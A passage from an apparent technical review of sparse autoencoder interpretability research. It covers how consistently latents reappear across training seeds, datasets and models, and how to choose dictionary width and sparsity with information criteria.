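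Training settings affect how much two runs overlap. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when they widened the dictionary or raised $k$, the number of latents that can fire at once, and more overlap when they trained for longer. Gerasimov and colleagues also found less overlap at higher $k$ in GPT-2, where raising it from 32 to 80 cut the share of latents that reappear in at least 95% of other runs from 62% to 50%.

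The effect of width is less consistent. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the width to 65,536, the share of latents that almost never reappear fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Feature splitting could lower agreement in wide dictionaries if runs divide the same general latent differently.

### Why the published figures disagree

Song and colleagues reported much higher agreement. Their TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. PW-MCC is an average similarity, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of the latents came back.

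Different measures can give very different impressions of the same two dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The average decoder similarity after matching was 0.45. 67% of latents had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, but only 2% were shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average similarity to the nearest latent, the share of latents with a neighbour above 0.7 similarity, and the share that passes Paulo and Belrose's rule.

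Averaging explains only part of the gap between 42% and 0.82. In one comparison of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, 83% of the pairs that Song and colleagues matched had a similarity above 0.58. Given the high average, most of these pairs probably also exceed 0.7, so the share above 0.7 would be well over 42%.

The experiments also differed. Song and colleagues used half as many latents and compared only decoder directions. They trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to, instead of the output of an MLP block. They tried several settings for each SAE design and reported the result with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia-160M, the best setting was $k=20$, the lowest of the six values they tried. Their figure is therefore closer to the best case for this model and width than to a typical result.

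The studies also disagree about which design is more repeatable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite on two other models:

| Study | Model | Measure | ReLU with L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | PW-MCC | 0.47 | 0.82 |
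| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | PW-MCC | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Latents reappearing in at least 95% of other runs | 81% | 52% |

Dead latents probably account for some of this reversal. A dead latent gets no training signal, so nothing makes its direction match one in another run. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M had many dead or nearly dead latents, and PW-MCC includes their near-zero similarities in its average. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs with Gao and colleagues' extra loss for dead latents. Neither group scored the other's SAEs, so it is unclear how much of the difference this explains.

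In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the ReLU SAE was more repeatable than the TopK SAE but explained less of the variance (83% versus 89%). Repeatability and reconstruction don't always trade off, however. A JumpReLU SAE and a TopK SAE both explained 90% of the variance, but only 4% of the JumpReLU latents almost never reappeared, compared with 12% of the TopK latents.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared six SAE designs on two language models and two image models, at matched widths and similar sparsity. No design was best on every measure. ReLU and TopK were among the strongest on how similar matched latents' values were on the same inputs, but weaker on how similar the latents' directions were.

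Choi and colleagues also found many duplicate latents in ReLU SAEs and many dead ones in some TopK SAEs. Duplicates can raise the average similarity because each copy of a direction that recurs across runs can have a match. In one test on Pythia-160M, a dictionary with about 3,200 duplicates scored 0.84 and a version with none scored 0.81. The first dictionary's score fell when they removed its duplicates.

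### What chance alone would produce

A similarity score means little without a null baseline, the score that a method obtains when there is nothing to find. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, this is 0.036. But matching picks the best of many candidates. Among $m$ random directions, the closest one to a given latent has a similarity of roughly

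$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

This formula gives 0.16 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, slightly above the more exact 0.15 given earlier. It gives 0.09 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

By this standard, even the PW-MCC of 0.47 for Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs is about three times what chance would produce. But an average can include pairs with nothing in common. In their TopK comparison on Pythia-160M, 2% of the matched pairs had a similarity below 0.2, barely above chance. A language model rated how alike the explanations of the two latents in a matched pair were, from 1 to 10. Pairs in the lowest similarity band averaged 1.7, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3.

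Chance similarity is higher in small models. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that performs a modulo-113 arithmetic task and has only 128 dimensions. The similarity between TopK runs eventually reached 0.73, 2.4 times the random baseline. That baseline was therefore about 0.30, twice the value for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions.

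Agreement also took much longer to develop than good reconstruction. Liu's reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Around that point, dictionaries trained from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 epochs. On the larger Pythia-410M, similarity reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline with enough training, at every dictionary width Liu tried.

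*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a similar delay in experiments with limited computing power and a stored set of activations. Reconstruction could appear converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training made the decoder directions more similar across runs, but agreement on when latents fire and what effects they have lagged behind. Low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that a second run would find the same latents.

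Liu also describes a case of false agreement. When training reset dead latents, the similarity between runs jumped to 0.89 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without resets. One likely reason for the jump is that resets point dead latents towards badly reconstructed inputs, so two runs on the same data may receive some of the same directions.

Random directions are a lenient baseline, because the directions in real dictionaries cluster. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline by rotating one whole dictionary at random, which preserves its clusters but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. Afterward, no latent had a match above 0.7. The rotation also removes any shared tendency to follow the directions in which activations vary most, so this test can't distinguish agreement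 on features from agreement on those directions.

As a different control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The share of latents that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply. High agreement therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned, rather than following automatically from training SAEs on activations from this architecture.

### Which latents return

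Comparing two runs shows how much their dictionaries overlap, but many runs are needed to tell which latents reliably return. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k=64$. They took one SAE at a time as a reference and measured how often each of its latents reappeared in the other 95.

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Paulo and Belrose found a much larger share of latents, 35%, only once, but they used a wider dictionary and a different part of a different model, and they also required the encoder weights to match.

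The stable and unstable latents responded to different kinds of text. A language model's explanations of unstable latents often mentioned spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor" or end in "el". Its explanations of stable latents more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

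Unstable latents also matter less to GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text. They fire on about 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them in the test described earlier. Explained variance barely fell, even though this removed more firings in total. But the test averages over all tokens, so a latent that matters only for a few rare words would hardly affect the result.

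Rare latents return less often, but rarity alone doesn't explain which ones fail to return. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 between matched latents that fire on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million, and 0.96 between those that fire most often. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents had partners in all eight other runs and the rarest had none, but many unpaired latents fired more often than the average latent shared by every run.

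Lim and colleagues tested whether a latent's properties in one run could predict whether it would reappear in others. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the small model Pythia-70m. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They then tried to tell the two groups apart with a simple classifier that used six statistics from one run, including how often and how strongly a latent fires and how much it contributes to reconstruction.

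The classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.869, meaning it had an 86.9% chance of ranking a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing would give 0.5, and firing frequency alone gave 0.610. The task was easier than predicting whether every latent was stable, because Lim and colleagues left out latents with a match in only one of the two other runs. They also left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. In Song and colleagues' data, similarity between runs was lowest below roughly that rate, so leaving out these latents may be why frequency predicted so little here.

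The best single predictor of whether a latent would return was crowding, the average similarity between its direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding alone gave an AUROC of 0.816. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to return than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while different runs could find different directions in a crowded region.

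This method could spare researchers from training many SAEs for every model, because a classifier trained on one model may work on another. The classifier trained on Pythia-70M scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, close to the 0.852 scored by a classifier trained on Pythia-160M's own labels. On GPT-2, it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the six statistics to GPT-2's ranges. It then scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2.

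On artificial data with known features, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how similar different runs' directions were to each other and how similar they were to the true ones. They caution that agreement between runs doesn't prove the directions are correct.

### Why the others do not return

The simplest explanation is that the SAEs need more training. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B by comparing SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs, the share of latents that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at these smaller token counts.

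These figures may overstate the agreement between independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues describe three matched pairs of ReLU latents in detail, and in two of the pairs, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries. That would be unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same weights.

More training removes only some of the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable latents kept growing at a slowing rate. Insufficient training can therefore explain much of the disagreement in short runs, but not the latents that still fail to return after 10 billion tokens.

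Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, as the data grow, SAEs trained on a full dataset and on a random part of it converge to the same latents. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that only one best solution exists, apart from the order of the latents. More data reduces random error in the loss but doesn't make either assumption true.

In the first version of their paper, from 2025, Paulo and Belrose attributed the disagreement to the loss's many local optima, where training can get stuck. They learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this helps explain why other researchers could match latents between neighbouring layers in that collection.

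Runs can find different features because they settle in different local optima, which may or may not be equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across a pool of runs, and these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well with fewer unstable latents than ordinary training produces.

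Runs could also diverge because each may have too few latents to represent all of a layer's features. In an artificial test with 800 true features and 80 latents, Song and colleagues measured a PW-MCC of only 0.60. When they made some groups of features more common than others, the common groups received a disproportionate share of the latents, which fits the finding that rare latents return less often. If a shortage of latents causes the divergence, wider dictionaries should agree more. They did at layer 4 of GPT-2, but not in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

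Gerasimov and colleagues favour another explanation. Several features may lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than there are features. Different runs can then describe that subspace with different sets of directions, so the subspace comes back even though its individual latents don't. A concept that forms a curve in activation space could have a similar effect if different runs cover the curve with different latents.

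In one experiment, researchers trained SAEs repeatedly on artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of the 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane, and each activation was the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and matched the true features poorly. This is expected because 20 features in a single plane violate the spark condition.

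However, the ambiguity was only partial. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations in which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted the contribution of the stable latents and grouped the remainders. The centres of the groups were much closer to the 20 true directions than the SAE's latents were. This procedure used the known number of features in the plane, so it wouldn't work directly on a language model. But it shows that the data can contain information about individual features that ordinary SAE training does not use.

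The evidence from GPT-2 itself is weaker. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the unstable directions, which is roughly the number of dimensions they occupy, with little-used dimensions counting for less. It was about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable directions. The main dimensions of one run's unstable set also captured another run's unstable set almost as well as that set's own main dimensions did. So the unstable latents share a region across runs, but that region is much larger than the plane in the artificial example. Stable latents pass the same overlap test, so the overlap can't by itself explain why the others are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that basis choice accounts for every unstable latent.

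Lim and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that many unstable latents are packed into small shared subspaces. Such latents should have close neighbours, but the latents that failed to return on Pythia-70m were more often isolated. To test whether crowded latents only seem stable because some direction in a dense region will always pass the 0.7 cut-off, Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fired in different runs. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, and even higher in the most crowded regions. The second-closest latent in the other run had almost no correlation with the original.

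This is good evidence that stable latents return as individual latents, not just as part of a shared subspace. It is weaker evidence about unstable latents, which have no match to compare. It also covers only what latents respond to, because Lim and colleagues did not test whether matched latents have the same effect on the model. Basis choice may therefore still explain some of the failures, but isolated latents that appear in one run but not others seem to need a different explanation. Lim and colleagues suggest that these latents may be artefacts of the starting weights.

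The clearest failure occurred when Lim and colleagues raised $k$, the number of latents allowed to fire. After 1 billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at $k=64$ and 56% at $k=128$, but only 3.4% at $k=256$. Most of the latents at $k=256$ were dead, and even among those that fired, only about 16% were stable. Adjusting the cut-off to each dictionary's own similarities raised the share of matches to at most 15%, and extra training made little difference.

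A possible reason is that an SAE that can use 256 directions for every activation faces hardly any sparsity constraint, so many dictionaries can fit the data about equally well. In the theory of unique solutions, the spark condition requires at least $2k$ dimensions, which at $k=256$ is 512, exactly the number Pythia-70m has. Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would explain why neither longer training nor a different cut-off solved the problem.

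Even the higher figures may be overestimates. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run its training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, and they did not test whether stable latents would still appear if the data were reshuffled.

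## What changes when the data or the model changes?

A seed test repeats a search on the same text and the same network. Researchers usually also want an SAE trained on web pages to be useful for chat conversations, and findings about one model to hold for the next. Neither is guaranteed, even if every new seed returns the same dictionary.

### Why the training text matters

The loss rewards an SAE for reconstructing whatever occurs often in its training text. Suppose that a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, always with strength $c$, and that its direction is perpendicular to all the others. Without a latent for this feature, the SAE misses its whole contribution. Adding one lowers the average squared error by

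$$p\,c^2$$

Giving a latent to a feature of strength 1 that is active on one token in 1,000 reduces an SAE's average squared error by 0.001. For a feature three times as strong that is active on one token in a million, the reduction is only 0.000009. An SAE with room for only one more latent therefore does better to use it for the first feature. If the second feature never occurs in the text, a latent for it doesn't reduce the error at all, even if the model relies on that feature in other text.

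The data used to train an SAE can change how many latents it needs to represent refusal in a chat model. Researchers compute a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average activation on harmful ones. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, looked for this direction in two SAEs for the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens, but one used the Pile, a large general collection of text, and the other used conversations with chatbots. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

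The latent closest to the refusal direction in the Pile SAE seemed to respond to mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb". The closest latent in the chat SAE responded to the end of a harmful request, where the model is about to refuse. Kissane and colleagues removed each latent's direction from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction suppressed refusals more than removing the Pile latent's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. The model therefore uses a direction that the Pile SAE failed to isolate.

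Explained variance barely reflected this. On chat text, the Pile SAE still explained 75% of the variance, compared with 81% for the chat SAE.

Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE to learn a latent for them, although harmful subjects are common there. The SAE's training text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on chat text with the base model, the version from before chat training, reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the Pile with the chat model itself. The researchers trained only one SAE for each combination of text and model, so the random seed may account for some of the difference.

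The pattern extends beyond refusal. On GPT-2, SAEs trained on different text collections share far fewer latents than SAEs trained on the same collection with different random seeds. Changing the SAE's design or sparsity usually has a smaller effect than changing the text.

Training on specialised text also has drawbacks. The chat SAE explained 74% of the variance on the Pile, compared with 81% for the Pile SAE. A reply in the comments on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* suggests that training on very narrow text might also increase feature splitting, because an SAE with few concepts to learn could use its spare latents for niche combinations.

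### Text that the model writes itself

If unfamiliar text gives poor dictionaries, text the model generates itself might give better ones. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) had models generate training text from only a start-of-document marker. They trained two TopK SAEs on this text with different seeds and counted the latents whose decoder directions matched with a similarity of at least 0.7.

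Training SAEs on self-generated text produced at least as much agreement between seeds as training them on instruction datasets, which differ from the text that the Pythia models learned from. On Pythia 2.8B, two seeds shared 29% of latents with self-generated text, 22% with each of two instruction datasets and 13% with a third. On Pythia 1.4B, they shared 71% with self-generated text and with each of the first two datasets, and 61% with the third. When the 2.8B model's SAEs trained on text from the 1.4B model instead of its own, the share fell from 29% to 23%.

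The advantage disappeared when Cho and colleagues compared self-generated text with the Pile and with FineWeb, a collection of web pages:

| Model | Self-generated text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| Gemma 2B | 39% | 39% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 11% | 9% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models have learned. With only two seeds per setting, differences of a point or two mean little, but the results give no reason to expect self-generated text to eliminate seed dependence.

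Comparisons between seeds also measure repeatability, not coverage. A model that seldom writes refusals unprompted would produce a training set with few of them. Training runs with two different seeds could then learn the same dictionary, with no refusal latent in it.

### Matching latents across networks

Comparing two networks is harder than comparing two SAEs on one network, because directions in different networks can't be compared directly. The networks may have different numbers of dimensions. Even two networks with the same design need not represent a feature along the same direction, because they can compute the same outputs if one network's activations are a rotated copy of the other's and its later layers are adapted to the rotation.

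McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, examined nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one copy failed on the others in most layers, where its explained variance was below zero. McCann then fitted a rotation for each pair of copies that best aligned their activations on the same text. With this rotation applied, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

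That recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems, because an SAE can reconstruct data that contain none of its features. On a much smaller toy network, McCann gave an SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the noise's variance.

Comparing firing patterns is a stricter test. By that measure, a rotation makes many latents usable on another network, but far from all. McCann ran the same SAE on two networks reading the same text and correlated each latent's values across the two. The average correlation was below 0.08 in every layer before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the layer.

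*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs trained separately on different models. It paired latents whose values correlated most strongly on the same tokens, then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common, and pairs that shared a latent with another pair. About 20% of pairs typically remained.

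For these pairs, Lan and colleagues compared the relations among latents, using two measures that a rotation doesn't affect. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds linear combinations that correlate strongly across the two sets of decoder directions. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether latents that are far apart in one dictionary are also far apart in the other. In middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for latents paired at random. RSA was only 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairs, so the distances between latents were much less similar across the two dictionaries.

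Random pairing is an easy baseline to beat, because latents paired at random are rarely about the same subject. Lan and colleagues also used a harder baseline, in which they shuffled the pairs within a single subject. For 24 latents about emotions in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83 with the correct pairs and 0.15 after shuffling. For 21 latents about countries in two Gemma models, it was 0.39 and 0.17, a difference that could be due to chance.

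The SAE search adds disagreement to every comparison of this kind. When Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70m with two different seeds, the average SVCCA similarity between SAEs for the same layer was only 0.38. These SAEs were trained on just 100 million tokens, which probably lowered the score. Still, if a latent has no match in another model, the cause may be a difference between the searches rather than between the models.

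### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train one dictionary for several models at once instead of matching separate dictionaries afterward. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four language models of about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a shared latent can have a different direction in each model.

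During training, all four models process the same text. Half the time, their activations jointly determine which latents are active, and the rest of the time, the activations of one randomly picked model determine this for all four. The loss also penalizes errors in reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' latent values. After training, the dictionary can be used with any one of the models alone.

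The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. The values of its latents correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as the values of latents that Ognev and colleagues matched between separate SAEs after training. Since the shared dictionary's training directly rewards this agreement, the result doesn't show that four independent searches would find the same features. Ognev and colleagues claim only that these models can share a dictionary.

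An earlier design, *SPARC* (2025), selects latents jointly, so all models use the same ones on each input. Much of the apparent agreement between models came from this joint selection, so it matters how researchers measure agreement. In Ognev and colleagues' tests, SPARC's latents correlated more strongly across models than SharedSAE's under joint selection, but less strongly when latents were selected separately for each model. With separate selection, SPARC's explained variance on Gemma-3 also fell from 63% to 25%.

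*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes an SAE for activations that small adapters first translate into a common space. On the same input, any two of the four models used to train the SAE shared about 24 of their 32 active latents. The overlap was just as high for a fifth model, OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. The SAE is therefore unlikely to have merely memorised quirks of the first four, although OLMo still needed an adapter.

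Sharing a dictionary can also make it less accurate. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data in which the same concept had one direction for images and another for text. A single SAE distorted these directions, while separate SAEs preserved them better and could still be paired afterward. SharedSAE uses a separate decoder for each model, so it doesn't force a concept to have the same direction in every model.

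### When the agreement comes from the starting weights

Two SAEs can agree partly because they started from the same weights, as the SAEs in the Gemma Scope collection did. If they have the same shape, latent 500 starts in the same direction in both. SAEs for neighbouring layers also train on similar activations, because the layers share a residual stream. Two latents that start in the same direction and train on similar activations will often learn the same feature, even where they would have learned different ones from independent starting weights.

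This is why Paulo and Belrose question the matches between neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope. The matched latents may still represent real features, but the agreement doesn't show that a search with fresh starting weights would find them.

Starting weights can even create a match where training found nothing in common. Suppose that two latents begin at the same direction $s$, of length 1, and training adds a different vector of length $r$ to each. If $s$ and the two additions are all perpendicular, the final cosine similarity is

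$$\frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

For $r=0.5$, this is 0.8. The two latents pass the usual cut-off of 0.7 although everything they learned is different.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that only 1% to 4% of latents matched at the 0.7 cut-off between SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds. Between SAEs for an original network and a lightly pruned version, in which some weights were set to zero, 50% to 80% matched. The comparisons between networks apparently used the same seed for both SAEs, which could account for much of the difference, so these figures don't establish that pruning the network changes the dictionary less than changing the SAE's seed does.

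Shared starting weights might also explain an odd result in McCann's experiments. The best-matched decoder directions from different networks had an average similarity above 0.9, yet the rotations between the networks looked completely random. A random rotation should reduce the similarity to about 0.18 for dictionaries of this size. SAEs that started from the same weights and kept much of their starting directions would produce both results.

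This confound matters less for Lan and colleagues' comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, which also used Gemma Scope. The two models have different numbers of dimensions, so their SAEs cannot start from the same directions, and the study paired latents based on when they fire. For models of the same size, researchers can remove the confound by training each SAE from a different seed and reporting how well SAEs from two seeds agree on one network alongside the agreement between networks.

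### Which claims survive

Claims about how a model organises information seem to hold across networks better than claims about particular latents do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares which inputs are neighbours in different models. The models usually agreed more when the inputs were represented by SAE latents than by the original activations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that even models trained separately on different languages arrange translated sentences similarly, up to a rotation. The same rotation could transfer factual content from one model to another, so the models also use some of this shared structure.

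Models tend to be most similar to others in the same family. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), which represents concepts as curved regions instead of single directions, reports strong alignment between the 8B and 32B Qwen models at similar relative depths, but only limited alignment across model families. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of identifying who receives an object in a sentence. Their score is near 1 when two models' methods can't be told apart by the similarity of their whole representations. It averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. A finding about one Pythia model may therefore hold for a larger Pythia model but not for GPT-2, even on the same task.

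A missing latent is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. Kissane and colleagues found no clean refusal latent in an SAE trained on the Pile, but they did find one in the same layer of the same model when they trained the SAE on different text.

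## How should the number of features and their sparsity be chosen?

Before training an SAE, researchers have to choose how many latents it will have and how many can be active at once, and they can't read either number from the model under study. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers choose the width (the number of latents), whereas the number of features is unknown. Reconstruction error alone can't determine either choice, because it usually keeps falling as the SAE gets wider or as more latents become active. Researchers therefore need a rule for when a better fit is worth the extra complexity, a problem statisticians call model selection.

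### Scores that weigh fit against complexity

An information criterion combines a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity. The two best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{AIC}=2q-2\ln\hat L,\qquad \text{BIC}=q\ln n-2\ln\hat L$$

Here $q$ is the number of adjustable parameters, $n$ is the number of data points, and $\hat L$ is the probability the model gives the data when its parameters fit best. Lower scores are better. An extra parameter improves AIC if it raises $\ln\hat L$ by more than 1, and improves BIC if it raises $\ln\hat L$ by more than $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$, which is 10.4 for a billion data points. BIC approximates how probable the data are under a model, averaged over all the model's possible parameter settings. Researchers also use BIC to score graphs of which variables influence which.

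The minimum description length principle (MDL) treats the choice as a compression problem. The best model $M$ is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data:

$$L(\text{data},M)=-\log_2 P(\text{data}\mid M)-\log_2 P(M)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model, and the second is the number needed to encode the model. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) explain in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* that the original version of MDL becomes equivalent to BIC as the amount of data grows.

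Researchers used these scores in dictionary learning long before SAEs. Ramírez and Sapiro described image patches in three parts: the dictionary, the coefficients and the remaining errors. For $p$ directions in $m$ dimensions, learned from $n$ patches, the dictionary's share of the description grows as

$$\frac{mp}{2}\log_2 n$$

*Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2010) proposed starting with a large dictionary and removing every direction that made the total description longer. On a collection of photographs, this removed only 6 of 256 directions. The resulting code took about 4 bits per pixel, half the size of the original images.

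The dictionary size chosen by minimizing description length depends heavily on the search procedure. For a single photograph of boats, Ramírez and Sapiro got 170 directions when they pruned a large dictionary, 34 when they added directions one at a time, and 20 with a faster version of the adding procedure. The three codes took 5.13, 5.19 and 5.22 bits per pixel, respectively. The largest dictionary was more than eight times the size of the smallest, but their description lengths differed by less than 2%.

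BIC can also set the sparsity. In *Model-based Sparse Coding beyond Gaussian Independent Model*, Xing, Xie and Zhong (2021) fixed the dictionary size and let each data point use one more direction at a time until BIC stopped falling. The procedure stopped at five active directions out of 100 for brain scans, and at two out of ten for gene activity in breast tissue.

### Why BIC hardly limits an SAE's width

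Language models supply so much data that BIC's penalty becomes tiny by comparison. Suppose that an SAE's errors follow a bell curve with the same variance in each of a layer's $d$ dimensions. Adding a latent then lowers BIC if

$$nd\,\ln\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{before}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{after}}}>q_{\text{new}}\ln n$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a new latent has 768 encoder weights, 768 decoder weights and a bias, or 1,537 parameters. With a billion tokens, the right-hand side is about 31,900 and $nd$ is 768 billion. The latent therefore lowers BIC if it reduces the unexplained variance by about 4 parts in 100 million. For AIC, 4 parts in a billion are enough.

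Adding a latent can lower BIC even when its feature is very rare. For example, an SAE might leave 10% of the variance unexplained and miss a feature whose squared strength, when active, is 1% of the total variance. Adding a latent for this feature lowers BIC if the feature occurs about 415 times in a billion tokens.

BIC's penalty is also too small to prevent needless splitting. Adding an identical copy of a "French text" latent would raise BIC, because the copy doesn't reduce the error. But the best direction for French news is unlikely to be exactly the same as the best one for French novels. If French text makes up 1% of tokens and the feature is as strong as in the last example, a difference of 0.7° between the two directions is enough for separate latents to give a lower BIC.

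Real SAEs behave as this arithmetic suggests. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 with 300 million tokens, at widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. Doubling the width from 49,152 to 98,304 cut the squared error by almost 6%, from 1.21 to 1.14. A cut of about 0.6% would have been enough to lower BIC. By this criterion, the widest SAE is the best of the eight, and there is no sign that BIC would stop falling at greater widths.

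BIC's derivation also makes assumptions that SAEs violate. It requires different parameter settings to give different models, with a single best setting around which the likelihood falls off like a bell curve. The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, so every solution has a huge number of equivalent copies. These copies do little harm because they are separate points. Continuous families of equivalent settings are a bigger problem. For example, a dead latent's decoder direction can point anywhere without changing the output, and two latents with the same direction can divide their activity in any proportion. BIC counts all of these parameters in full, although some have no effect.

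Another difficulty is that the $\hat L$ in the formula is for the best possible fit, but training stops at a local optimum. Two seeds at the same width will almost certainly differ in unexplained variance by far more than 4 parts in 100 million, so a comparison between neighbouring widths would mostly reflect differences between seeds.

Tokens aren't independent data points either, because neighbouring tokens share much of their context. If a billion tokens carry only as much information as 10 million independent ones, the threshold rises to about 3 parts in a million, which is nearly 80 times higher but still very low.

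Finally, an SAE's errors have structure, because they include features that the SAE hasn't learned and mistakes that its encoder makes. Ramírez and Sapiro met the same problem with images and modelled the error as a mixture of measurement noise and systematic deviation. When the error has structure, additional latents can keep explaining more of it, and a criterion that treats it as noise will count each improvement as a newly discovered feature.

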